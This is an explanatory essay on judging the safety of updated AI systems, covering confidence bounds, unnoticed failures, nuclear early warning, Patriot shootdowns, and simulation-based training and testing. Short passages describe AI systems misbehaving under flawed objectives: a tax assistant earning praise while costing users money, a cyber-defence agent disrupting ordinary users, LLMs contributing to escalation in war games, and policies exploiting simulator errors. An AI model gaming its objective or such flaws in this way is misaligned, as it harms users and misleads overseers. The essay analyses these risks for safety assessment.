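The strictest way to treat an updated system is to restart its record of use from zero. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) explains that IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions.

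This would be very demanding for a robotaxi company. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the average trip were six miles long, the fleet would drive about three million miles a week with passengers and need about 100 weeks to reach 300 million. A company that updated its software twice a year would drive only 78 million miles on each version, enough to establish an upper bound of 3.8 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

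The strict rule makes sense because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, a bad repair can make a system worse by any amount. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. An update can also improve performance in one place and damage it in another, as with the chest X-ray models that Wu and colleagues retrained for new hospitals.

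Extrapolating from a series of repairs may not shorten the wait. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which testers removed bugs from a program one at a time. After the first repair the program failed on 98% of inputs, and after the sixth on fewer than one in a thousand. If that trend continued, the program would meet a standard of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. The trend also may not continue, since Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large systems reliability eventually levels off, and a further fix is as likely to do harm as good.

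Still, discarding the whole record seems wasteful when the developer has changed very little. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how much evidence can carry over. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states a few beliefs that evidence can support, without having to specify a complete prior. The method then finds which prior compatible with those beliefs gives the worst result.

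The belief that connects the two versions is that the new one is no worse than the old:

P(*p*_new ≤ *p*_old) = *c*

Here *p*_old and *p*_new are the probabilities that the old and new versions fail when they have to act, and *c* is the assessor's confidence in the claim. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails at most once in a thousand demands, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues calculate the following worst cases for the new version.

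| Failure-free tests of the new version | Worst-case expected probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 |

Before any tests, the assessor can't rule out that the new version fails every time. Ten tests without a failure make that very unlikely, and after a thousand the expected failure rate is close to the limit claimed for the old version. More tests lower it almost no further, because nothing in the assessor's stated beliefs suggests that either version fails less than one time in a thousand. The expected rate does keep falling if the assessor can also argue that the old version may be perfect. With even odds that it is, the worst case after 10,000 tests falls to about 0.00004. Engineers can sometimes argue that a simple program for shutting down a reactor may be perfect, but it's hard to see how anyone could argue this for a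 large neural network.

Littlewood and colleagues show that it is optimistic to use everything the assessor believes about the old version's failure rate as the prior for the new one, even if the new version is certainly no worse. The improvement may have turned a bad system into one that is just good enough to pass the tests, so passing them rules out less than it would have for the old version. In one of their examples, the worst case after 10,000 clean tests is 0.00014, while reusing the old beliefs gives about 0.00008.

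Salako and colleagues apply the method to a self-driving car. Suppose its developer can justify 90% confidence, before any driving, that the car will have no more than one fatal crash per 10 billion miles. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability lies just above one per 100 million miles, so the odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1. For 95% confidence they have to reach 19 to 1. Each clean mile improves them slightly, and the number of miles required is the solution of

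exp(−0.99 × 10⁻⁸ *n*) = 9/19

which is about 75.5 million. The saving of more than 200 million miles comes entirely from the initial 90%, which the developer has to support with evidence from design and analysis.

The method also gives a strange result when the assessor uses evidence from an old version to assess a new one. More clean miles on the old version reduce the number that the new version needs, but beyond a certain point they increase it. This happens because the stated beliefs leave some probability that the old version is extremely safe and the new one slightly too dangerous, and a very long clean record for the old version makes that combination more plausible. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to the worst-case probability that software will operate without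 failure.

All of this depends on the confidence *c*, which needs some basis. Salako and colleagues describe some cases where *c* can be high. If the developer leaves the system alone and adds an independent monitor that can take the safe action, the new version should fail only in situations where the old one also failed. If the developer repairs a known defect, the assessor can look up how often similar repairs have made things worse. High confidence is harder to justify for a retrained neural network, because retraining can change its response to any input. The developer's history of past updates is probably the best guide, but it includes only the regressions that somebody noticed, and it will usually contain no examples of a failure that happens once in 50 years.

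### Failures that leave no record

The calculations so far assume that somebody notices every failure. If people notice only a fraction *d* of failures, the rate of noticed failures is *d*λ. When people notice one failure in five, the chance of discovering the once-in-50-years fault during a five-year version drops from 9.5% to 2%. The rule-of-three bound also loosens, from 3/*n* to 3/(*dn*).

Some failures go unnoticed because they look like successes. When a model overlooks a small tumor on an X-ray, the patient goes home reassured. If another hospital finds the tumor a year later, its doctors may have no reason to ask which software read the earlier scan. Butler and Finelli point out that in testing, somebody has to determine whether each answer is correct, and that this often takes much longer than producing the answer. A developer may pay to have a few thousand test cases checked, but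 rarely everything the model does in use.

Acting on a warning can also destroy the evidence that it was correct. Suppose the dam alarm sounds, the operators lower the reservoir, and the dam stays up. They may have prevented a failure, or there may have been nothing wrong. If the developer records this as a false alarm and trains the next version on it, that version may learn to ignore real erosion. An inspection might show whether the alarm was correct. Otherwise, the cleanest experiment would be to ignore a random selection of alarms, but no dam owner would agree to that.

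Safety drivers create the same problem in test vehicles. When the driver takes the wheel, nobody finds out whether the car would have braked in time. Engineers can continue the scene in a simulator, but the answer depends on how well the simulator predicts the car and the people around it.

Near misses are much more common than accidents, so a developer who logs every close pass of a cyclist could detect a change within days. However, the log contains only what the developer has defined as close, and pedestrians who jump out of the way seldom report it. Estimating an accident rate from near misses also requires the ratio between them, which an update can change. A new version might pass cyclists at a smaller distance but control that distance more precisely, so that close passes increase while collisions decrease. The developer would need collision data to confirm that decrease.

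### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes low-stakes from high-stakes settings in a 2021 post, *Low-stakes alignment*. In a low-stakes setting, no single decision or small group of decisions matters very much. People care about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain it, so the developer can correct errors after they happen. In a high-stakes setting, a single error can do unacceptable damage before the developer can correct it.

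By this definition, the stakes depend partly on how quickly the model can be updated. A fault in a pricing system that loses a small shop $1,000 a day is a nuisance if the developer can retrain the system within a week, but it might bankrupt the shop if the next version is two years away. Freezing a model for long periods can thus turn a low-stakes setting into a high-stakes one, even if each error does no more harm than before.

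Low-stakes and high-stakes settings are harder to tell apart when each error is small and goes unnoticed. Imagine a chat assistant that answers tax questions, where one answer in fifty costs the user $40 in missed deductions. The setting looks low-stakes because no single answer matters much. Users never discover the errors, and many thank the assistant, so the developer receives very positive feedback. After ten million answers, users have lost $8 million, and further training on their reactions won't stop the losses.

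This example doesn't refute Christiano's argument, which requires an objective that correctly scores the behavior people want. The tax assistant's objective, user satisfaction, doesn't do that. Christiano introduced the low-stakes case partly to separate the problem of finding a correct objective from the problem of preventing rare disasters. Even when each error does little harm, errors get corrected only if somebody can see them within a reasonable time.

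Minor errors that go unnoticed are still far easier to handle than rare disasters. The developer could pay accountants to check 1,000 randomly chosen answers, and they would find about 20 wrong. If they found none, the rule of three would put the error rate below 0.3%. Checking 1,000 ordinary days at the dam, however, would reveal nothing about how the alarm responds to slow erosion. Audits can also miss errors, because experts may not recognize some of them and a random sample may include few of the cases where they are concentrated.

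### Missile warning and nuclear decisions

Nuclear crises have the highest stakes and almost no relevant data. *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a background paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024), explains that today's missile early-warning systems use rule-based AI, whose developers set the rules. These systems identify a launch and its trajectory from satellite or ground sensors, then pass the information to human operators to validate. All nine nuclear-armed states are interested in more advanced military AI, but secrecy makes it hard to know what they plan for their nuclear forces.

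States test missiles and launch space rockets, so a missile-warning system has some real launches to learn from, but there has never been a nuclear missile attack. A decision-support system, which would analyze a crisis and suggest responses, has even less to learn from. SIPRI warns that the shortage of real nuclear crises increases the risk of errors and unpredictable results in such systems, especially as few of the historical examples reflect a world with several nuclear rivals. States also keep their intentions vague to deter attack, which makes the few available examples harder to interpret.

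Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) argue in a later SIPRI report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, that the lack of data pushes developers towards large language models, which have learned from general text. They doubt that these models can give sound advice under extreme time pressure, and cite studies and war games in which the models contributed to escalation or nuclear use. War games can generate any number of crises, but their outcomes depend on what the designers and players believe about nuclear war.

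Messmer (2025) is somewhat more hopeful in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the British think tank Chatham House. She thinks AI could reduce the danger if faster analysis of sensor data gave leaders more time to decide. But she says the difference between peacetime and crisis data is a key obstacle, because a system trained on other kinds of crisis could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one.

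Messmer and the 2025 SIPRI report discuss the false alarm of September 1983, when a partly automated Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new and relatively untested. He judged the alarm false and didn't report an attack. Messmer explains that the system had mistaken unusual sunlight passing through clouds for missiles.

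After 1983, engineers had a real example of a false alarm but still none of a missed nuclear attack. Developers can therefore use field feedback to make such a system raise fewer alarms, as with the dam, but not to measure how much sensitivity it has lost. Fear of missing a stealthy attack creates the opposite pressure, and Su and colleagues report that it may lead states to adopt more automation, and to adopt it faster. Neither pressure shows developers where to set the threshold, so they have to rely on physics, simulated attacks and judgment.

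SIPRI cites experts who expect states to keep rule-based systems in the nuclear domain because a failure would do so much harm. That seems wise for launch detection, where the physics is well understood and engineers can inspect the rules. Messmer recommends that all nuclear-armed states follow Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, who agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions. Such an agreement would be valuable, but feedback would still be rare, and a leader who decides without AI might still rely on a warning that AI produced.

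### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Hand-written rules can also fail when war differs from what their designers expected. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Messmer notes that this happened despite the involvement of human operators. Patriot was automated but did not learn from data. Its designers, like the developer of a frozen model, had to decide in advance how it would treat situations they had rarely or never observed.

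The British board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The board considered the classification rules too broad for the threat from Iraq, because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The electronic system that should have identified the Tornado as friendly wasn't working, and the crew had about a minute to decide.

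In findings published in 2005, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and said that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and with some 60 Patriot units deployed, the board estimated potentially millions of encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft.

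At that scale, even a very small error rate can kill people. If Patriot misidentified and engaged one friendly aircraft in every million encounters, two million encounters would produce two shootdowns on average. By the rule of three, the army would have needed about three million encounters without such an error before the war to show that the rate was no higher than one in a million. Peacetime exercises could hardly have provided that many.

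Training exercises had given some warning, however. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic identification system had performed poorly in many of them, and the board could not understand why a lasting repair had never received enough support.

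## How a simulator produces an update

When real failures are too rare to learn from, a developer can simulate them and use reinforcement learning to train the candidate version on the simulations. Each round of training needs a situation, a score for what the candidate did in it, and a change to the weights.

### One pass through the loop

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a paper from the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi, describes a loop of this kind. The company's researchers further trained an existing driving policy in a simulator.

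The researchers began with recorded scenes from NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark. For each scene, the simulator needs a map, the positions of the car and everything around it, and the first camera images. A developer can turn one scene into many by moving a parked van or having a pedestrian step out half a second later. In another part of the project, the researchers kept a scene's roads, weather and background traffic, and changed only how the car itself or one vehicle they added nearby behaved.

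The policy receives camera images and the car's recent movements, and proposes a path. A simple vehicle model calculates where the car would end up, and the simulator generates the images the car's cameras would record there. The policy then proposes another path.

At each step the program also calculates a reward. A second neural network, the value network, predicts how much reward the car will collect from its present state onwards. The training algorithm then works out how far the step beat that prediction:

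δ = *r* + γ*V*(next state) − *V*(present state)

Here *r* is the reward for the step, *V* is the value network's prediction, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the network predicted 4.0, the step brought a reward of 0.5, and the network now predicts 4.2. With γ at 0.99, δ is about 0.66, so the step went better than expected. The algorithm adds up δ over the steps that follow, giving later ones less weight. It then makes the chosen path more likely if the total is positive and less likely if it is negative.

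The algorithm, called proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits the size of each change. At a common setting, the training objective stops increasing once a path becomes 1.2 times as likely as it was before the update, so a few lucky runs can't drastically change the policy. The updated policy then drives through more scenes, and the process repeats.

The retrained policy had 4 collisions in 1,000 test scenes (0.4%), compared with 12 (1.2%) for the better of two policies without this training. It made almost the same progress along its routes (84.5% against 84.7%), so it didn't avoid collisions simply by driving too cautiously. But the counts are small. If the two policies were equally dangerous, chance would split 16 collisions at least this unevenly about 8% of the time. The test also ran entirely in simulation.

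### Who decides that an outcome was good

Xiaomi's reward is a weighted sum:

*r* = *k*₁*r*₁ + *k*₂*r*₂ + …

The car earns points for moving forward and for keeping all four corners on the drivable part of the road. It loses one point for a collision, another for badly leaving the road, and some amount for harsh braking or steering. It also loses points for near misses, based on the time left before two road users would hit each other if neither changed course. The penalty is zero at three seconds or more, half a point at 2.25 seconds, and a full point at 1.5 seconds or less.

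Engineers multiply each term of the reward by a weight *k*. The weights determine how the policy trades one term against another. Suppose, for illustration, that full progress for one step adds 1 to the reward and a collision subtracts 20. A policy that maximizes this reward will accept a one-in-ten chance of a collision whenever doing so gains more than two steps' worth of full progress. Engineers can't determine the right penalty by measuring tires or traffic, because it depends on a judgment about how much danger is acceptable to avoid a given delay.

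The same thing happens in cyber defence. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists who train AI agents to defend computer networks in simulation. Domain experts typically write the reward, for example −2 when an attacker takes over a computer, −1 for restoring a computer, and +0.1 for each step the agent leaves the network alone. Restoring one computer therefore cancels the reward from ten steps of leaving the network alone. If a hospital would rather restore ten healthy computers than leave one infected, someone has to change these values.

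Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The virtualization gap is the difference between the simulated network and the real one. The modeling gap covers how the developer translates the problem into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. A perfect copy of the network would close only the virtualization gap.

Simulation has one big advantage for scoring. At the hypothetical dam, nobody can tell whether an alarm was correct once the operators have lowered the reservoir. A simulator has a complete record of whether erosion was present, because a programmer specified it, and it can run the same day again with the reservoir left full. People don't have to judge each run, because they decide how to judge runs when they write the scoring rule. They may revisit the rule if they notice the candidate doing something strange.

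### Four kinds of simulator

A developer can choose among several kinds of simulator, and often combines them.

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written physics | Equations, maps and 3D models | Positions, forces and rendered images | Effects that nobody wrote into it |
| Log replay | A recording of real events | The recorded scene, with the new version's decisions | How others would have reacted to those decisions |
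| Closed-loop simulation with reacting agents | A starting scene and a behavior model for each agent | A scene that develops differently after each action | Behavior outside the agents' models |
| Learned world model | Starting images and actions, often with a map or text | Generated video, sometimes with other sensor data | Whether a plausible outcome is physically correct |

*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes how CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, combines a video game engine, hand-built vehicles, buildings and roads, and a physics engine that calculates how the vehicles move. Engineers can inspect every equation in a simulator of this kind, but such simulators often leave out details such as air resistance or changing light.

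In log replay, surrounding traffic repeats its recorded behavior, so the simulator doesn't have to invent it. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) replayed the surrounding vehicles in 500 scenarios from Waymo's public data, using 400 for training and 100 for testing. Recorded traffic doesn't react, so if a new version of the car brakes earlier than the original did, the car behind may drive into it. A pedestrian who waited for the original car will also wait for the new one, even if it stops to let her cross. The researchers therefore added adversarial traffic, which departs from the recordings to create dangerous encounters.

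If the simulated agents react, the driver behind can brake. That driver may follow a simple rule, such as keeping a two-second gap, or be controlled by a neural network trained on real traffic. But the candidate learns to handle simulated drivers, who may be more polite or more predictable than real ones. In network defense, Hicks and colleagues warn that simple simulated attackers produce brittle defenses. They also recommend simulating ordinary users, since without them a defending agent may learn to keep attackers out by disrupting everybody's work.

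### Learned world models

Here, a world model is a neural network that has learned from video how scenes change. *X-World* (2026) describes one for driving. The network receives a short video from all the car's cameras, the car's next actions and, optionally, instructions about the scene. It generates the video those cameras would record. Since the video depends on the actions, a policy can drive in it.

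Waymo also uses a world model, which builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo's model produces both camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with laser light). Engineers can control it by changing the car's actions, rearranging the road and the traffic, or typing a description of the weather or the whole scene (Waymo, 2026). For instance, they can replay a moment when the car yielded and see what might have happened if it had kept going, or generate a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant. Waymo's announcement consists mostly of sample videos and includes no measurements of how well the simulated events match real ones.

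Before world models, developers who wanted realistic images usually reconstructed a scene in 3D from recordings of a single drive. This works well close to the recorded route, but the recordings don't include areas hidden from the cameras, such as the space behind a parked truck. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, compares one such simulator, NuRec, with OmniDreams, a world model trained on about 21,000 hours of driving in 15 countries. Their video was similarly realistic close to the recorded route, but farther away NuRec's deteriorated quickly while OmniDreams' remained much more stable.

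The researchers also ran four driving policies through 501 scenes in each simulator, and both simulators ranked the policies in the same order. They call this direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world. That claim seems too strong, because they compared one simulator with another rather than with real driving. They also counted an incident only if the car was within four meters of its recorded path, while a developer needs a world model mainly for what happens farther from that path.

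*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* compares simulator results with road tests for six versions of Xiaomi's driving policy. Both ranked the versions in the same order on dangerous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.84. With only six versions, however, a measured correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.98, so the result is encouraging but doesn't prove much.

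In OmniDreams, a recording or a separate traffic program normally supplies the positions of other cars as moving boxes, and the network turns the boxes into realistic images. The video can therefore look photorealistic even when the drivers in it behave unrealistically. NVIDIA also trained a variant that can work without some of the boxes, so that engineers can insert an unusual object, such as an elephant, into the first image and have the network generate its motion. But a convincing video of an elephant isn't evidence of how a real one would react to a robotaxi. More generally, Liu and colleagues point out that a generated future can look plausible and still be physically unsafe.

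The four-camera version of OmniDreams generates 16 frames at once, so the paths of the car and the traffic must be fixed for 533 milliseconds at a time. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about seven meters in that time. The video also gets less realistic the longer a simulation runs. In a 20-second run, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. The method takes a lot of computing power. With four cameras, one NVIDIA GB300 processor generates only 12 frames per second, and it takes four processors to exceed the 30 that count as real time.

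A world model also needs examples of rare events before it can generate them well. Xiaomi's researchers collected about 78,000 clips of collisions and other unusual physical events, roughly 0.6% of their training data. About 66,000 came from graphics engines or other video generators, so most of these clips were themselves simulated. The researchers checked the generators' instructions for errors in details such as braking distance and reviewed the videos by hand. This should catch obvious mistakes, but a reviewer might miss a subtle error in how cars slide on ice.

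### Fitting the simulator and varying it

Every simulator contains numbers that somebody has to choose, such as the friction between a tire and the road. System identification means choosing them by fitting the simulator to measurements. Engineers run an experiment on the real machine, simulate the same experiment, and look for the settings θ that make the total squared error as small as possible:

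Σ (measured result − simulated result with θ)²

In a simple model, a car's stopping distance is *v*²/(2μ*g*), where *v* is the speed at which it starts braking, μ is the friction coefficient and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If a real car braking from 20 meters per second, about 45 miles per hour, stops in 29 meters, μ must be about 0.7. On a wet road it might need 41 meters, which gives a μ of 0.5.

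A simulator can fit the test data well and still have the wrong settings. When the brakes rather than the tires limit a car, its deceleration is the braking force divided by its mass, so a heavy car with strong brakes and a light car with weak ones can produce identical test results. With four passengers in each, the two cars would slow at different rates. Engineers can find the right settings by weighing the car or repeating the test with a load. The dam's engineers have a harder problem, because they can fit their simulator to years of ordinary seepage without learning anything about how seepage rises before a failure.

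Domain randomization deals with uncertain settings by training across many of them. Instead of setting μ to 0.7, a developer might draw a new value between 0.3 and 0.9 for each run, so the same car needs anywhere from 23 to 68 meters to stop. The candidate has to learn to drive in a way that works across the range. Liu and David distinguish visual randomization, which varies things like lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomization, which varies physical properties such as mass and friction. OpenAI used dynamics randomization to train a policy for a robotic hand, varying the size and mass of objects and the friction in the simulator, and the policy then worked on a physical hand. Liu and David also cite an object detector trained on images with randomized lighting, textures and poses, which did better than one trained on real data alone.

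Randomization can reduce performance. For example, a car that can't sense how slippery the road is may learn to leave a gap long enough for ice even when the road is dry. A narrower range gives better performance if it contains the true value, so developers often use system identification to find the center of the range, then randomize around it to cover the remaining uncertainty.

The developer still has to think of the right thing to vary. The dam company could randomize how quickly seepage rises. If the range ran from a few hours to several weeks, training would include the slow erosion that its present classifier misses. But if the engineers were sure that seepage always rises within a day, they might vary the rise from two hours to twenty and still leave out slow erosion. Randomization can also fall short when the developer varies sensible things, as it did with delays and friction on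 Mao and colleagues' four-legged robot.

### Importance sampling

Randomizing settings doesn't make rare events common. Suppose a candidate crashes on one simulated trip in a million, and the developer wants to estimate that probability with a relative error of 10%. If *p* is the probability and *n* is the number of independent runs, the expected number of crashes is *np*. For rare events its standard deviation is about √(*np*), so:

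relative error ≈ √(*np*) / *np* = 1/√(*np*)

An error of 10% requires *np* = 100, or 100 crashes. At one crash per million runs, plain sampling needs about 100 million runs.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous runs more common and then corrects for having done so. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of a run *x* in ordinary simulated traffic and *q*(*x*) is its probability under the altered sampler, then each run gets the weight

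*w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

The developer adds up the weights of the runs that end in a crash and divides by the total number of runs. Suppose the altered sampler makes every crash 10,000 times more likely, raising the overall crash probability to 1%. Each crash then has a weight of 0.0001. The developer still needs about 100 crashes for the same precision, but now gets them in about 10,000 runs, a ten-thousandth as many as with the original sampler. The estimated crash probability is 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one in a million.

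Real samplers rarely achieve constant weights, and uneven weights can give misleading estimates. Suppose half of the one-in-a-million probability comes from cars that cut in and half from falling cargo. The developer considers only the cars, and builds a sampler that raises cut-in crashes to 1% but leaves cargo crashes as rare as before. In 10,000 runs there will almost certainly be no cargo crash, so the estimate will be half the true value, with a misleadingly small margin of error. If a cargo crash does occur, its weight of about 1 will raise the estimate to around 100 times the true value.

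Even a perfect sampler gives only the probability of an event in the simulator, which may differ from its probability in the real world. If real pedestrians step into the road three times as often as simulated ones, more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting for that difference.

The weights matter for training too, because a policy trained on the altered traffic as if it were ordinary may learn to treat every other driver as likely to hit it, and brake for all of them. Developers can use the weights to reduce the influence of the dangerous runs, or mix those runs with ordinary driving.

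### Searching for likely failures

Sometimes a developer needs an example of a failure more than an estimate of how often it happens, because they can repair a fault after seeing it once. Adaptive stress testing searches for such examples. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, to find near mid-air collisions that a new aircraft warning system failed to prevent.

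The method treats the system under test as a black box and trains an opponent that controls the disturbances around it, such as sensor errors or what a pedestrian does. The opponent looks for a sequence of disturbances *x*₁, *x*₂, … that ends in a failure and has the largest possible value of

Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ)

where *p*(*x*ₜ) is the probability of each disturbance, given what has happened so far. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so this finds the most likely route to a failure. If a run ends without one, the opponent receives a penalty, which can be smaller the closer it came. This gives it something to learn from before it has caused its first crash.

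For example, a car might hit a pedestrian if she steps out at an unusual moment (one in 100) and a sensor briefly misses her (one in 1,000), a combined probability of one in 100,000. It might also crash if three sensors fail independently, each with a probability of one in 1,000, but the combined probability is then one in a billion. The search should favor the more likely failure, which engineers would probably also want to fix first.

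The probabilities again come from whoever wrote the model of the disturbances. The search can also miss failures, so a developer can't take a search that finds none as proof of safety.

An opponent with no limits on its behavior will find useless failures, such as ramming a car that cannot escape. *Dynasto* (2026) addresses this by training one hostile vehicle on a simulated two-lane highway and rewarding it only for valid failures. The reward uses safe following distances, calculated from how hard each vehicle can brake, to favor collisions that result from plausible behavior. Someone still has to define "valid", and a definition that is too strict will exclude the kinds of reckless drivers found on real roads.

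### The Michigan study

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) is the best-known attempt to combine hostile traffic with accurate probabilities. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to test a self-driving car. Most of the time, the surrounding vehicles behaved as vehicles do in recordings of real traffic. At selected moments, one of them made a dangerous maneuver with a probability that a neural network had learned.

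As with Real-DRL, nearly every moment in training such traffic is uneventful. Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe this as a basic obstacle to making self-driving cars safe with deep learning. Real-DRL trains on more of the dangerous moments. Feng and colleagues instead estimated how likely a crash was within a short time, such as the next second, deleted the moments with no real possibility of one, and joined up the rest.

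In one experiment, researchers trained the eight vehicles nearest the car to cause a crash, giving a reward of 20 for a crash and zero otherwise. Their method discarded 80.5% of the complete runs and 99.3% of all time steps. The vehicles learned to cause crashes from the remaining data, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress.

For the safety tests, the researchers used a different reward, which penalizes crashes with large importance weights. This pushes the traffic to produce the more natural kinds of crash more often and makes the estimate less variable. The researchers trained the traffic on data from a separate, fixed policy. When they trained it on its own latest behavior instead, the tests underestimated the car's crash rate.

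On a simulated two-lane highway, with runs of 400 meters, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 190 million tests with ordinary traffic and about 91,000 with trained traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were around 20,000 times more common in the trained traffic (3.21 per thousand runs, compared with 1.58 per ten million), but the saving was only about a tenth of what constant weights would have allowed, because crashes with uneven weights each provide less information. The estimate therefore needed about 290 crashes with trained traffic, compared with about 30 with ordinary traffic. A simulated roundabout gave a similar saving, from 8.9 million tests to 3,760. The researchers report that testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster across all their experiments.

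They describe their estimates as unbiased, meaning that on average the estimates match the results from simulated ordinary traffic. How closely they match real traffic depends on how well the recordings represent it. According to Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), an announcement from the university's vehicle research center, the data behind its simulations come from sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit. Drivers in Phoenix or Beijing may behave differently.

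The researchers also used a real car, a Lincoln running open-source driving software. It drove around a highway test track and an urban one while its computer received the positions of virtual vehicles. The tires, brakes and computing delays were real, which removes some possible simulator errors, and the other cars couldn't hurt anybody because they were virtual.

All of this work measured a car's safety without improving it. Feng and colleagues suggested that the near misses their method generates could also speed up training, but left that for later work. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that researchers have since trained driving algorithms on simulated data that include near misses as well as crashes, and measured a 90% improvement in a vehicle's safety performance at Mcity's test facility. Near misses are sensible training data because they can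 give a policy examples of successful escapes. But the 90% figure comes from a test facility, and public roads may contain dangers that neither the simulator nor the track includes.

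## How a simulator's errors pass into the model

A policy trained in a simulator learns the simulator's mistakes along with everything else. Liu and David describe the reality gap as propagating from the simulator into the AI model. The size of a mistake is a poor guide to the harm it does, because a policy can recover from some mistakes within a second, while training rewards the policy for relying on others.

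### Errors that build up over time

If a simulator gets one step slightly wrong, it starts the next step from the wrong state, so errors can add up. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning theory, gives an upper bound on the resulting gap between a policy's value in the simulator and its value in the real world.

Suppose that the policy earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and that a reward *t* steps ahead counts for γᵗ, where the discount γ is below 1. The policy's value *V* is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, which can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). Two numbers describe the simulator's errors:

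- εᵣ is the largest error in the simulated reward for any state and action.
- εₚ measures errors in what happens next. For each state and action, take the absolute difference between the simulated and real probability of every possible next state, and add these up. The largest such total is εₚ, which can range from 0 to 2.

The lemma is then:

|*V*(simulator) − *V*(real)| ≤ εᵣ/(1 − γ) + γεₚ/(2(1 − γ)²)

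To prove the bound, let *D* be the largest difference in value from any starting state. In one step, the simulator's reward can be off by at most εᵣ. The simulator can also assign a probability of up to εₚ/2 to the wrong next states (half of the total error, because any probability one state gains is lost by another), and arriving in a wrong state changes the later value by at most 1/(1 − γ). Errors in the remaining steps add at most γ*D*. So *D* ≤ εᵣ + γεₚ/(2(1 − γ)) + γ*D*, and solving for *D* gives the bound.

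A simulator's errors matter much more when the model plans further ahead. Suppose the rewards are exact and εₚ is 0.01, so the simulator misplaces at most half a percent of the probability at each step. With γ at 0.99, values run from 0 to 100, and the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/(2 × 0.01²) = 49.5, about half of the scale. With γ at 0.9, the same error can shift the value by at most 0.45 on a scale of 10.

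This is a worst case, and most errors do far less damage. For example, a walking robot might earn 1 point per step and never fall in the simulator, but fall in reality with a probability of 0.005 at each step. Its real value is about 67 instead of 100 if it can't get up again, but 99.5 if it loses only one step's reward and then carries on. Both cases have the same εₚ, so a developer with limited time should look first for errors with permanent consequences.

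The lemma also depends on the simulator's largest error in any situation. If the simulator is completely wrong about a single situation, εₚ is 2 and the bound is 9,900 on a scale of 100, which is too large to be of any use to the developer. The dam company faces this problem because its simulator may be excellent for ordinary days but wrong about slow erosion.

Developers can limit the buildup of errors by starting simulated runs from recorded real situations and keeping them short. This especially helps with learned world models such as NVIDIA's OmniDreams, whose video became less realistic as a run continued. But short runs leave out slow consequences. A one-day simulation of the dam can't show seepage that rises over several weeks. Liu and colleagues also point out that steps that are safe individually can still form an unsafe sequence.

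### Errors that favor the candidate

The simulation lemma applies to a policy chosen in advance. Training instead searches for the policy with the highest simulated score, and a policy can score highly because it is good or because the simulator overestimates its performance.

Suppose a developer compares 20 candidates that are equally good in reality, and the simulator adds an independent, normally distributed error to each score. The expected error of the winner, in standard deviations, is

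*n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

where *n* is the number of candidates, φ is the standard normal density and Φ(*x*) is the probability of a value below *x*. For 20 candidates this comes to about 1.87. If every candidate would really score 80 and the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner will score about 89. With 1,000 candidates it will score about 96.

More simulated runs reduce only random error. If a candidate model brakes late and the simulated tires grip too well, its score will be too high by the same amount in every run.

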